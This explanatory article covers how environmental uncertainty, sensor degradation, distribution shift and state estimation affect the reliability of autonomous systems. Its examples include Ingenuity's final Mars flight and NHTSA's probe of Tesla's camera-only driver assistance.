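# How an unpredictable environment shapes the behaviour and reliability of autonomous systems

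## The loop between an autonomous system and its environment

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its environment, processes what it senses and acts on the result without further human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, aircraft autopilots and some spacecraft. The environment is everything outside the machine that affects what it senses or the results of its actions, including people and other machines. Because the machine responds to its environment, its behaviour depends on where it is as well as on how engineers built it, so a machine that works well in one place can fail in another.

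The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the subject of autonomy out of concern about weapons that select their own targets. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes "automatic" machines, which repeat fixed movements, from "automated" ones, which adjust to feedback, and "autonomous" ones, which also analyse their own situation. It then treats automated and autonomous machines as a single class because there is no clear technical distinction between them.

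### One robot on a pavement

An autonomous system and its environment form a closed loop, in which the system's action changes the situation it senses next. For example, a delivery robot's cameras and wheel counters produce raw signals many times a second. Software uses these signals to estimate the robot's position, the line of the kerb and the location of a moving shape ahead, which is probably a pushchair. A planner then works out a path to the left of the pushchair, and motor controllers turn the wheels. As the robot moves, its cameras get a different view, and the pushchair's owner notices the robot and steps to the same side. The next round of sensing therefore starts from a situation that the robot's last move helped create.

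The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls the stages of the loop See, Think and Act. In a working machine, these stages run at the same time but at different rates. The book gives typical rates for a small drone: object detection runs about 30 times a second, the planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while the three-dimensional map of the surroundings updates only twice. Some parts of the machine therefore use older information about the world than others. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres between map updates.

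If engineers had perfect knowledge of a system and its environment, they could program every movement in advance, as Antsaklis (2020) points out in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*. He therefore defines autonomy relative to particular goals and uncertainties. A system is autonomous with respect to them if it can reach every goal, whichever of the uncertainties arise, without outside help. He compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which means little without a stated criterion. An airport train runs on rails that nobody crosses, so its main uncertainty is the flow of passengers through the doors. A car in a city, even one that never leaves its lane, has to cope with traffic lights, drivers who cut in, pedestrians, and weather that affects both the sensors and the braking distance.

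### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the best-known illustration of how the loop shapes behaviour. In "The Psychology of Thinking", in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he describes an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant angles to the right to ease a climb and goes round a pebble, so its path is crooked but tends towards home. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might think a skier had made it, or a boat sailing upwind. Simon's hypothesis is that the ant is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour largely reflects the complexity of the beach. He imagines building a machine of the ant's size, with similar legs and senses and a few simple rules for climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles it can't cross. He suggests that another small creature with the same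 home might well follow much the same path.

The delivery robot could run on a rule nearly as short. It heads for the house, passes any obstacle on the wider side, and waits if neither side is wide enough. This rule produces a straight line on an empty pavement, but on market day it produces weaving, reversing and long stand-offs with shoppers, though no programmer specified any of these. An engineer who knows the rule still cannot predict the robot's path without knowing where the stalls and shoppers are, and a test on an empty pavement shows very little about how the robot will behave on market day.

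Simon called this an empirical hypothesis, on the condition that behaviour reflects the environment to the extent that the creature adapts well. Where adaptation stops, the few limits of its inner workings show in its behaviour. This condition matters a good deal for machines. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, tested fourteen robot policies on the same 8,000 simulated tasks with the same sudden changes. (A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system has sensed or believes to an action.) All fourteen did worse after the changes, but they failed differently. Fast-WAM dropped from 43.4% success to 0.3% when noise appeared in its sensor data, while X-VLA's performance fell most when the camera moved. Because all the policies faced the same tasks and changes, these differences came from the policies themselves.

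### The loop in two lines

Engineers usually write the loop as a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

y(t) = h( x(t), v(t) )

The variable t counts the cycles. The state x(t) is the facts about the system and its environment that determine what happens next. For the delivery robot, these are its own position and speed, those of the pushchair, and the wetness of the slabs. The action u(t) is the command to the wheels. The disturbance w(t) covers every influence on the next state that neither x nor u accounts for, such as a gust of wind or a loose slab. The function f determines the next state from these three. In the second line, y(t) is the observation, or the sensor readings; v(t) is noise, the error in those readings; and h describes how the sensors represent the state, including what they leave out. The policy closes the loop by computing the next u(t) from the observations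 so far. Engineers write the policy. They can influence f and h by choosing better tyres or cameras, but both depend mostly on the street.

Gammelli and colleagues introduce the model without w and v. In that version, the present state and the future inputs determine the future exactly, and how the system reached its present state is irrelevant. With a disturbance in the first line, the state determines only the probabilities of what follows.

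An example with invented numbers shows how the two error terms combine. The robot should stay 1.00 metre from the kerb, and its policy is to correct half of any deviation it measures. It starts at exactly 1.00 metre, but the sensor reads 1.10, so the policy moves the robot 5 centimetres towards the kerb. In the same cycle, a tilted slab pushes it another 10 centimetres in the same direction, leaving it at 0.85 metres. The false reading caused 5 centimetres of this deviation and the slab caused 10, but even a perfect next observation would show only the total.

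The engineer has to decide which variables to include in the state x. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and speed may be enough for a car in city traffic, whereas a model of a racing car must also include the engine, tyres and suspension. Anything the engineer leaves out still affects the machine, and the model treats its effect as a disturbance.

### What makes an environment hard

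The sensors miss much of the state. When a parked van hides a child, y(t) contains nothing to distinguish this from a van with no child behind it. The effect of an action also varies by chance. On the same wet slab, the same wheel command may move the robot 48 centimetres once and 51 the next time.

Environments also change, sometimes in the middle of a task. Rain makes a brick surface reflective, which alters h, and frost reduces grip, which alters f. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of one such change by running every simulated task twice with identical actions up to a certain moment. In one of the two runs they then moved the target, shifted the camera, inserted an obstacle or made one of five other alterations. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across the fourteen policies. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but that figure understates the effect, because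 SmolVLA succeeded only 26.1% of the time without the change and then failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved. MolmoAct2, the strongest policy under change, lost 20.8% of its earlier successes. Having the policies observe more often did not close the gap at any interval tested. The figures come from simulated arms handling objects, so they do not carry over to pavements, but the paired design does rule out the explanation that the tasks were too hard from the start.

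The people in the environment, such as the owner of the pushchair, also have policies, and the robot is among the things they observe. Part of f is therefore other people's decision-making, which can change as they get used to the robot. For example, children who discover that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it.

The last difficulty is that the list of variables may itself be inadequate. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012) observe in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* that for many applications people cannot feasibly anticipate every condition an adaptive system will meet. They also list the system's own actions as a source of trouble, because these may change its surroundings in unforeseen ways. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the chosen variables and categories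 are adequate. If the robot's model has no entry for wet cement, its belief (its probability distribution over possible states) assigns wet cement no probability, and the software will classify the grey surface as something else.

### Chance, ignorance and distribution shift

Engineers sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could in principle reduce it. A robot faces aleatoric uncertainty about how the next gust will push it and epistemic uncertainty about how well its tyres grip a surface that nobody has measured.

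Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible with more knowledge) depends on the model. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an introduction from the German research institute Fraunhofer, classes human behaviour as aleatoric, but a robot that could read a pedestrian's gaze might predict some steps that would otherwise look random. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that full knowledge of a coin's physical state would allow better guesses than chance, so uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model becomes epistemic in another. Researchers still disagree about how to use the terms. According to *Position* (2025), one school counts as aleatoric everything that a given class of models can never remove, while the other objects that a better class of models might remove some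 of it. In practice, a safety engineer needs to know what would reduce a particular uncertainty, and at what cost.

The phrase "more data" turns out to need care as well. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the standard decomposition:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Y is the outcome to predict, D is the data so far, J is a hidden fact about the world, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty about Y that would remain for someone who knew J. The second term, the mutual information, is how much learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y, and researchers use it to measure the epistemic part.

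Young then constructs a case with two locations. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips that have no connection with J. The task is to predict the label at the second location, which equals J. The aleatoric term is zero, and the epistemic term stays at one bit however much data arrives from the first location. A single observation at the second location removes it. In the pavement example, suppose the hidden fact is whether the tyres hold on ice, and warm driving has no bearing on it. Ten million kilometres driven above freezing would not reduce the uncertainty, but one metre on ice would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

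The construction is extreme, since wet roads do provide some information about icy ones. Young's result for partial overlap is closer to ordinary engineering. When a small fraction of the data comes from the relevant conditions, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one delivery in 10,000 meets ice, a run of 1,000 deliveries has about a nine in ten chance of including none. Engineers also can't rely on the machine to detect this gap. They often estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among separately trained neural networks, but Young proves that under one form of training this disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty persists.

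The move from warm streets to icy ones is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The nominal size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested one learned policy for household tasks under four kinds of shift, each at three strengths. The policy succeeded 73.8% of the time in unaltered conditions. Under the most damaging kind of shift, its success rate fell to 55.0%, 22.5% and zero as the strength increased. Lighting shifts changed the rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" therefore needs to specify which shift it means.

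### Reliability and predictability

A machine can do exactly what its makers intended and still have consequences that nobody foresaw. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a system does what it should without failures or unintended effects, from predictability. Predictability can mean knowing how the system works (the narrow sense) or knowing what will result from using it in a particular situation (the broad sense).

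The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine. It may be highly reliable, going off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense, because anyone can understand the mechanism. But nobody knows who or what will step on it, or when. A landmine contains no learning and hardly any processing, so complicated software cannot cause this unpredictability, although the ICRC adds that machine learning also brings unpredictability of the narrow kind. A machine can also be predictable but unreliable, if people know well what it generally does but it often breaks down.

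Suppose a delivery robot is designed to halt whenever anything comes within half a metre, and it does so in all 1,000 trials. Its owner still cannot predict which corner it will block this evening, for how long, or which pedestrians it will force into the road.

The ICRC concludes from cases like these that reliability and predictability are not inherent in a system's technical design, but also depend on the nature of the environment, the system's interaction with it, and the complexity of the task. Engineers have long included this dependence in their definition of reliability. The *Reliability (glossary)* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its function "under stated conditions" without failure for a given period. The *reliability* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's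 vocabulary, uses the phrase "under given conditions" and counts environmental conditions among them. Adams, in the NASA explainer *Reliability*, treats a reliability statement as complete only when it gives a probability, a function, a time and a set of conditions. His example is a navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as required for the next 10 hours in flight, where the probability is meaningless without the condition "in flight".

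A defender of design might answer that a machine's whole profile, its failure rate in each possible condition, does belong to the machine. That is largely right, and it helps to show what the ICRC's claim amounts to. Let c stand for a condition:

P(failure) = sum over all c of P(c) × P(failure | c)

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the robot fails on 0.5% of deliveries on clear pavements and 10% in snow. In a town where 1% of deliveries meet snow, it fails on about 0.6% of all deliveries. In a town where 30% do, the same design fails on about 3.4%, more than five times as often. The towns differ only in the first factor in the sum, which is how often each condition occurs. The second factor, the robot's failure rate in each condition, is the same in both.

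The engineering definition also only works if someone can state the conditions. This is manageable for a radio unit in an aircraft, where the conditions are temperature, vibration and hours of use. No list of conditions for a pavement would be complete, so a reliability figure for "urban pavements" is an average over the conditions that happened to occur during the trials. Broad predictability requires even more, since the user has to know which conditions will arise, when, and whom they will involve. For a landmine, P(detonation | step) is close to 1 but the rest is unknown, so a better fuse would make the mine more reliable without helping the user predict who will step on it.

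The ICRC observes that aircraft autopilots are much easier to make predictable than self-driving cars because airspace varies less than a street does. Engineers can make a machine more predictable by confining it to simpler conditions, though no test programme covers every condition that remains. The ICRC (2019) also told governments discussing autonomous weapons that the risk of violating the laws of war increases with the time between a weapon's activation and its use of force, because the user's judgement is based on the circumstances at activation and the environment may have changed since.

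## What the environment does to sensing

An autonomous system acts on its sensor readings, so weather or terrain that corrupts them can cause a bad action even when the rest of the machine works correctly. These effects enter the equations of the loop through the sensor function h and the noise v. Most driverless vehicles and outdoor robots use some combination of cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. Each relies on a different physical signal and is therefore degraded by different conditions.

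### How the sensors work and fail

A camera counts the photons that reach each pixel during a short exposure. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel receives N on average, any single count is typically off by about √N. The error is about 1% for 10,000 photons in daylight and 10% for 100 photons at night. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Each pixel also has a maximum count, and the image is plain white wherever light from a low sun exceeds it. Mud or a raindrop on the lens hides the same part of every image. A car's reflection in a puddle or shop window can look like a real car.

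Of the four sensors, only cameras capture colour, such as that of a traffic light. However, a single image is not enough to determine distance, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Two cameras side by side can triangulate the distance if software finds the same feature in both images, but the blank side of a white lorry may have no feature to match.

Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, which takes about 0.67 microseconds for an object 100 metres away. It supplies its own light, so it works well in the dark, but bright sun adds background noise. Raindrops, snowflakes and exhaust fumes reflect some of the pulses and create false points in the air. A wet road can reflect the beam forwards, away from the sensor, so that the surface disappears from the data. Glass or polished metal can make objects appear where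 none exist. Dirt on the sensor's window blocks part of the view. Lidar can measure the distance to a blank wall, but in a long, smooth tunnel every scan looks the same, so the scans do not show how far the vehicle has travelled.

Radar does the same with radio waves. Car radars typically use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unaffected. Darkness and glare don't affect radar either, but heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat, and wet snow packed over the sensor can block it. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching, from the change in the frequency of the echo. It captures detail poorly because the beam spreads. From an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the beam is about 4 metres across at a distance of 100 metres, wider than most traffic lanes. With a simple radar, it is therefore hard to distinguish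 a stopped car from a sign or bridge above the road, and echoes that bounce off a guard rail can look like a second vehicle.

A satellite receiver measures how long time signals take to arrive from several satellites. It needs at least four, because it has to work out three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Fog, glare, darkness and featureless ground hardly affect it, but buildings do. If a wall blocks the direct signal and the receiver picks up a reflection that has travelled 30 metres further, the measured distance to that satellite is 30 metres too long. In a tunnel there is no signal. Satellite positioning also gives only the machine's own location, so it can't detect a pedestrian in front of the machine.

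### What fog does to light

The physics of fog shows how quickly range disappears. Fog scatters light out of its path, and the fraction that survives over a distance d is

T(d) = exp(−βd)

where β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of a direct beam remains, so a visibility of 100 metres means a β of about 0.03 per metre. For a camera, the contrast of an object 50 metres away falls to 22% of its clear-air value. Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so its return from the same object falls to 5%.

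Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lidar can just detect a certain object at 200 metres in clear air. Its return also weakens with the square of the distance, so the range R in fog satisfies

(200/R)² = exp(2βR)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the sensor's estimated range is about 48 metres, even without counting false returns from the droplets. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. At 50 kilometres an hour it would have enough room, so whether the loss of range is dangerous depends on the car's speed.

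The machine's movements can also change the quality of its readings. A car that follows a lorry too closely in the rain, for example, gets spray on its cameras. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Murky water absorbs and scatters light, and sound, the usual alternative, arrives late and with echoes, so what an underwater robot can detect depends closely on where it positions itself and how it moves.

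### Repeated looks and extra sensors

A sensor that often misses things may be acceptable if its misses are independent, because it gets many chances to detect each object. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector misses an object in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Several misses in a row are much more likely if one lasting cause produces them. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera 10% of the time, and that the detector misses everything during those periods and nothing otherwise. It still misses 10% of frames on average, but the probability of five misses in a row is close to 10%. At the 30 frames a second that Gammelli and colleagues give for a small drone, five frames take a sixth of a second, and the sun barely moves in that time.

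Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Suppose that glare is present 5% of the time and causes 90% of objects to be missed, while the miss rate at other times is just under 6%. The average is again 10%. For each condition c, let q(c) be the miss rate in that condition. The probability of n misses in a row is then

P(n misses) = sum over all c of P(c) × q(c)ⁿ

| Cause of the misses | One frame | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
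|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Mostly chance, some glare | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| Lasting glare only | 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

In the middle row, five consecutive misses are about 3,000 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent, and five more looks reduce the risk by less than half. All three detectors miss in 10% of frames, so an engineer has to measure how long runs of misses last to tell them apart. The same problem affects methods that combine measurements over time, since the simplest of these treat successive errors as independent.

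If two sensors each miss 1% of objects and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object one time in 10,000. But suppose that 1% of driving takes place in fog, where each sensor misses 80% of objects, and that each misses about 0.2% the rest of the time. Each still misses about 1% overall, but both miss the same object 0.64% of the time, which is 64 times as often as if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these shared misses happen in fog.

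Replacing one of the two sensors with a radar that misses 5% of objects in all weather cuts the pair's misses to 0.05% of objects, about a thirteenth as many as before, even though the radar alone misses five times as many objects as the sensor it replaces. A second sensor is most useful when it fails under different conditions from the first, even if it is worse on its own. Cameras and lidars fail under more similar conditions than they might appear to, because fog droplets scatter the light that both depend on.

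Designers also have to decide what the machine should do when its sensors disagree. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it misses every object that either one misses, about 6% of objects for the camera and radar in this example. A poor rule for combining two sensors can therefore make a car perform worse than it would with one.

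### Recognition networks on unfamiliar input

Clean sensor data still has to be interpreted. In most modern systems, a neural network does this after training on images in which people have labelled the objects. For each object, a typical network computes a score z for every class it has learned, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car, and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / sum over all classes j of exp(z(j))

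If a network with only these three classes receives an image of a woman on a horse, it might compute scores of 6 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for car, which the formula turns into 99% confidence that she is a cyclist. The formula compares the known classes only with one another and has no term for how much the object resembles anything in the training data. A high confidence therefore means only that "cyclist" fits far better than the alternatives.

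Confidence can even rise as the input becomes less like the training examples. In the simplest case, with two classes, confidence depends on the gap between their scores, which grows in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. An input on the cyclist side of the boundary but far beyond all the training examples therefore gets a higher confidence than an ordinary cyclist. Many deep networks behave similarly far from their training data. Pixel values have limits, so a real image can only be so far from the training examples, but the formula does not lower confidence because an image is unfamiliar.

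A detector can also treat an unfamiliar object as background and report nothing. Fog often has this effect because it weakens the edges and textures that the network relies on, which lowers the scores below the detection threshold. For a vehicle, missing a horse can be worse than labelling it a bicycle, because a planner will usually avoid a mislabelled object but cannot respond to one that is missing from its data.

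A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be right. A common repair for an overconfident network is to divide all its raw scores by a constant before applying the formula that turns them into confidence scores. This lowers the network's confidence without changing its labels. With a constant of 2, it labels the woman on the horse a cyclist with 88% confidence instead of 99%. Engineers choose the constant using a set of labelled test images, so the confidence scores are calibrated for conditions like those in the images.

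Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in the conditions that matter. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in clear weather but only 60% of the time in fog, and 5% of them come from fog. Overall, 88.5% are right, which is close to the 90% the score implies. But a planner that relies on the score in fog will be wrong four times as often as the score implies. This kind of calibration also covers only the detections the network makes, so a pedestrian it misses has no score to check. Some designs therefore add a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar input.

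### Ingenuity's last flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity shows how a change of terrain can make a sensor ineffective even when it is working normally. NASA planned up to five test flights over 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 over almost three years and covered more than 30 times the planned distance.

Mars has no satellite positioning system, so Ingenuity had to work out its own movement. It did this partly with a black-and-white camera that pointed straight down and took 30 images a second in flight, according to *Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Cameras* (Maki, 2025). Software tracked rocks, ridges and other features from one image to the next and used their apparent motion to help calculate the helicopter's position, velocity and attitude (its tilt and heading). For a level camera over flat ground, horizontal speed is height multiplied by the rate at which the ground sweeps past. If a pebble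 seen from 12 metres up shifts by 0.05 radians a second, the helicopter is moving at 0.6 metres a second. The camera can't measure motion this way when the ground has no features to track.

Engineers designed the system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles, and it was more than adequate for the first five flights. Later flights took Ingenuity into a different part of Jezero Crater, where steep sand ripples offered little texture. On 22 December 2023, its 70th flight crossed the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand that it had ever flown over, as JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) records. (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the helicopter.)

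Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reconstructs the flight from flight data and later photographs. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began its descent 19 seconds into the flight, and at around 20 seconds its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

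The navigation system was supposed to estimate velocity accurately enough to keep the helicopter's vertical and horizontal speed within narrow limits at landing. The photographs indicate that navigation errors instead led to a high horizontal speed at touchdown. In the scenario the investigators consider most likely, Ingenuity struck the slope of a sand ripple hard, then pitched and rolled. The sudden change of attitude overloaded the spinning rotor blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. The rotor system also drew too much power, which cut off communications. Contact resumed the next day, but the images that revealed the damage arrived only six days after the flight.

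The investigators had no eyewitnesses and no flight recorder to recover, and Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, acknowledged that the data also allowed other scenarios. According to SpaceNews, he thought the root cause was poor navigation over visually bland terrain, possibly combined with steep local slopes. The loss of visual features is better supported than the exact order in which the blades broke, because data sent during the flight recorded the loss, while the order had to be reconstructed.

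The flight also shows that taking more images does not always help. At 30 images a second, the camera could have taken several hundred between the loss of features and the landing, but all of them would have shown much the same sand. Ingenuity also carried a laser altimeter, but it measured height and could not replace the missing measurement of horizontal speed. The 71 earlier flights were not strong evidence that Ingenuity could land safely there, since most of the experience came from ground with more texture.

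### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The largest current dispute about sensing on public roads concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software, which regulators call the degradation detection system, to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver.

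The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that NHTSA had yet to analyse. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

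Tesla began work on a software update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the count is missing crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented them from being identified consistently.

In the latest public step, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 requests and a deadline of 12 August. The investigation is an engineering analysis, which is the agency's last investigative step according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), but NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged" in the letter. Electrek's headline refers to an internal document that Tesla had already given to the agency. NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood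 about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments.

The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. This failure matters because the driver is in effect the second sensor, and fog and low sun impair human eyes too. The driver may also have stopped paying attention. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks whether statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate.

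Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made for using only cameras. The first is that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. This is a reasonable concern when a coarse radar reports a bridge as an obstacle and the software has to choose between the radar and the cameras. But the argument is about average performance, and a radar that adds noise on a clear day may still be the only useful sensor in fog. His second argument is that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial one should be enough. Human drivers do show that driving by sight is possible, but they also crash in fog, and careful ones slow down.

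In April 2025, Tesla claimed that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Working from raw pixel counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum or remove the randomness of the light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare adds 10,000 photons to a pixel in which a distant car makes a difference of 50. Software can subtract the 10,000, but random variation of about 100 remains, which is twice the signal. Averaging over many pixels would help more with large objects than with small ones. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the method and a list of the cars that have it.

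Jalopnik argues for using several sensor types because poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Fog does have little effect on radar, but it also reduces lidar's range. Radar is well suited to detecting a large metal vehicle ahead, which is what FSD missed in the additional crashes that Tesla's responses revealed. It is less good at detecting pedestrians, who reflect radio waves more weakly. The physics is therefore a reason to add radar for at least some of these crashes, but it does not establish how many radar would have prevented.

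A direct comparison would need figures that are not yet public. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven in similar conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather. It has also requested the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone.

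## How the system estimates the state of the world

A single sensor reading rarely determines the state. One lidar scan, for example, contains positions but no speeds. Autonomous systems therefore combine each new reading with earlier readings and data on their own movements to form a belief about the state. The planner chooses actions based on this belief, so an error in it can cause a bad action even when every sensor works.

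### The Bayes filter

Most estimation methods are versions of the Bayes filter, which Gammelli and colleagues present as a repeated cycle of prediction and correction. The filter needs two models, the probabilistic versions of f and h. The motion model, p(x' | x, u), gives the probability of each next state x' after action u in state x. The sensor model, p(y | x'), gives the probability of each reading y in state x'.

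The filter first predicts where the system may be after its action:

predicted(x') = sum over all x of p(x' | x, u) × belief(x)

It then compares this prediction with the new reading. States that make the reading likely gain probability, and states that make it unlikely lose it:

new belief(x') = p(y | x') × predicted(x') / p(y)

Dividing by p(y), the overall probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

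Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot is equally likely to be outside house 1 or house 2, and that only house 3 has a red door. The robot tries to move forward one house. This works 80% of the time, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. Its camera then reports a red door. The camera reports one 90% of the time in front of a red door and 10% of the time in front of any other door.

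| House | Before the move | After prediction | Chance of a "red door" report | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 40% | 90% | 86% |

The move spread the belief over three houses, and the camera report then concentrated it on one. Movement usually adds uncertainty, and an informative reading removes some of it. In a corridor of identical doors, the belief may keep several peaks until the robot reaches something distinctive.

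The filter carries only the new belief into the next cycle, so it doesn't have to store old readings. This is valid only if the state includes everything from the past that helps to predict the future, a condition called the Markov property. If the engineer leaves the slipperiness of the pavement out of the state, for example, the filter treats five slips in a row as independent chance events and predicts the sixth move with the same confidence as the first.

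The correction step also only multiplies. If the models give a state zero probability, it stays at zero whatever the sensors report.

The sums are easy for three houses, but a real robot has a continuous position and many other variables. The sums then become integrals that are usually too hard to compute exactly, so engineers approximate them. A particle filter represents the belief with a large number of sample states. This allows the belief to have several peaks but takes a lot of computing. A Kalman filter keeps only an average and a measure of spread, which is fast but allows only one peak. According to Gammelli and colleagues, many systems use the first kind of method to find their rough location, such as which corridor they are in, and then switch to the second for fast tracking.

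### One update of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is exact when the motion and sensor models are linear and all the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot is tracking its distance from a parked van. The model predicts 10 metres with a variance of 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 metres. The laser measures 12 metres with a variance of 1. The filter calculates a weight called the gain and uses it to combine the two:

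gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the measurement because the laser is more precise than the prediction. The estimate's variance, 0.8, is smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement because both contribute information. With a poor laser, whose variance was 16, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate 10.4 metres.

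The measured distance does not appear in the formula for the new variance. If the laser had measured 19 metres, nearly twice the predicted distance, the variance would still have fallen to 0.8. The filter's reported uncertainty therefore depends on what the engineers assumed about motion and noise, and a run of bad predictions does not increase it. If the engineers assumed too little error, the filter can be badly wrong and still report a small variance.

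Most robots have nonlinear motion or sensors. The extended Kalman filter handles these by replacing each curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Gammelli and colleagues warn that the filter's estimate can diverge from the true state if the models curve strongly or the initial estimate is too far off.

### How a filter comes to reject a correct reading

The gap between a measurement and its prediction is called the innovation. In the example, its variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24 metres. Engineers often screen out faulty readings with a gate, which typically discards anything more than three standard deviations from the prediction, or 6.7 metres here. If the models are right, the gate discards only about one good reading in 370. It also blocks errors such as a stray reflection at 60 metres, which would otherwise move the estimate by 40 metres.

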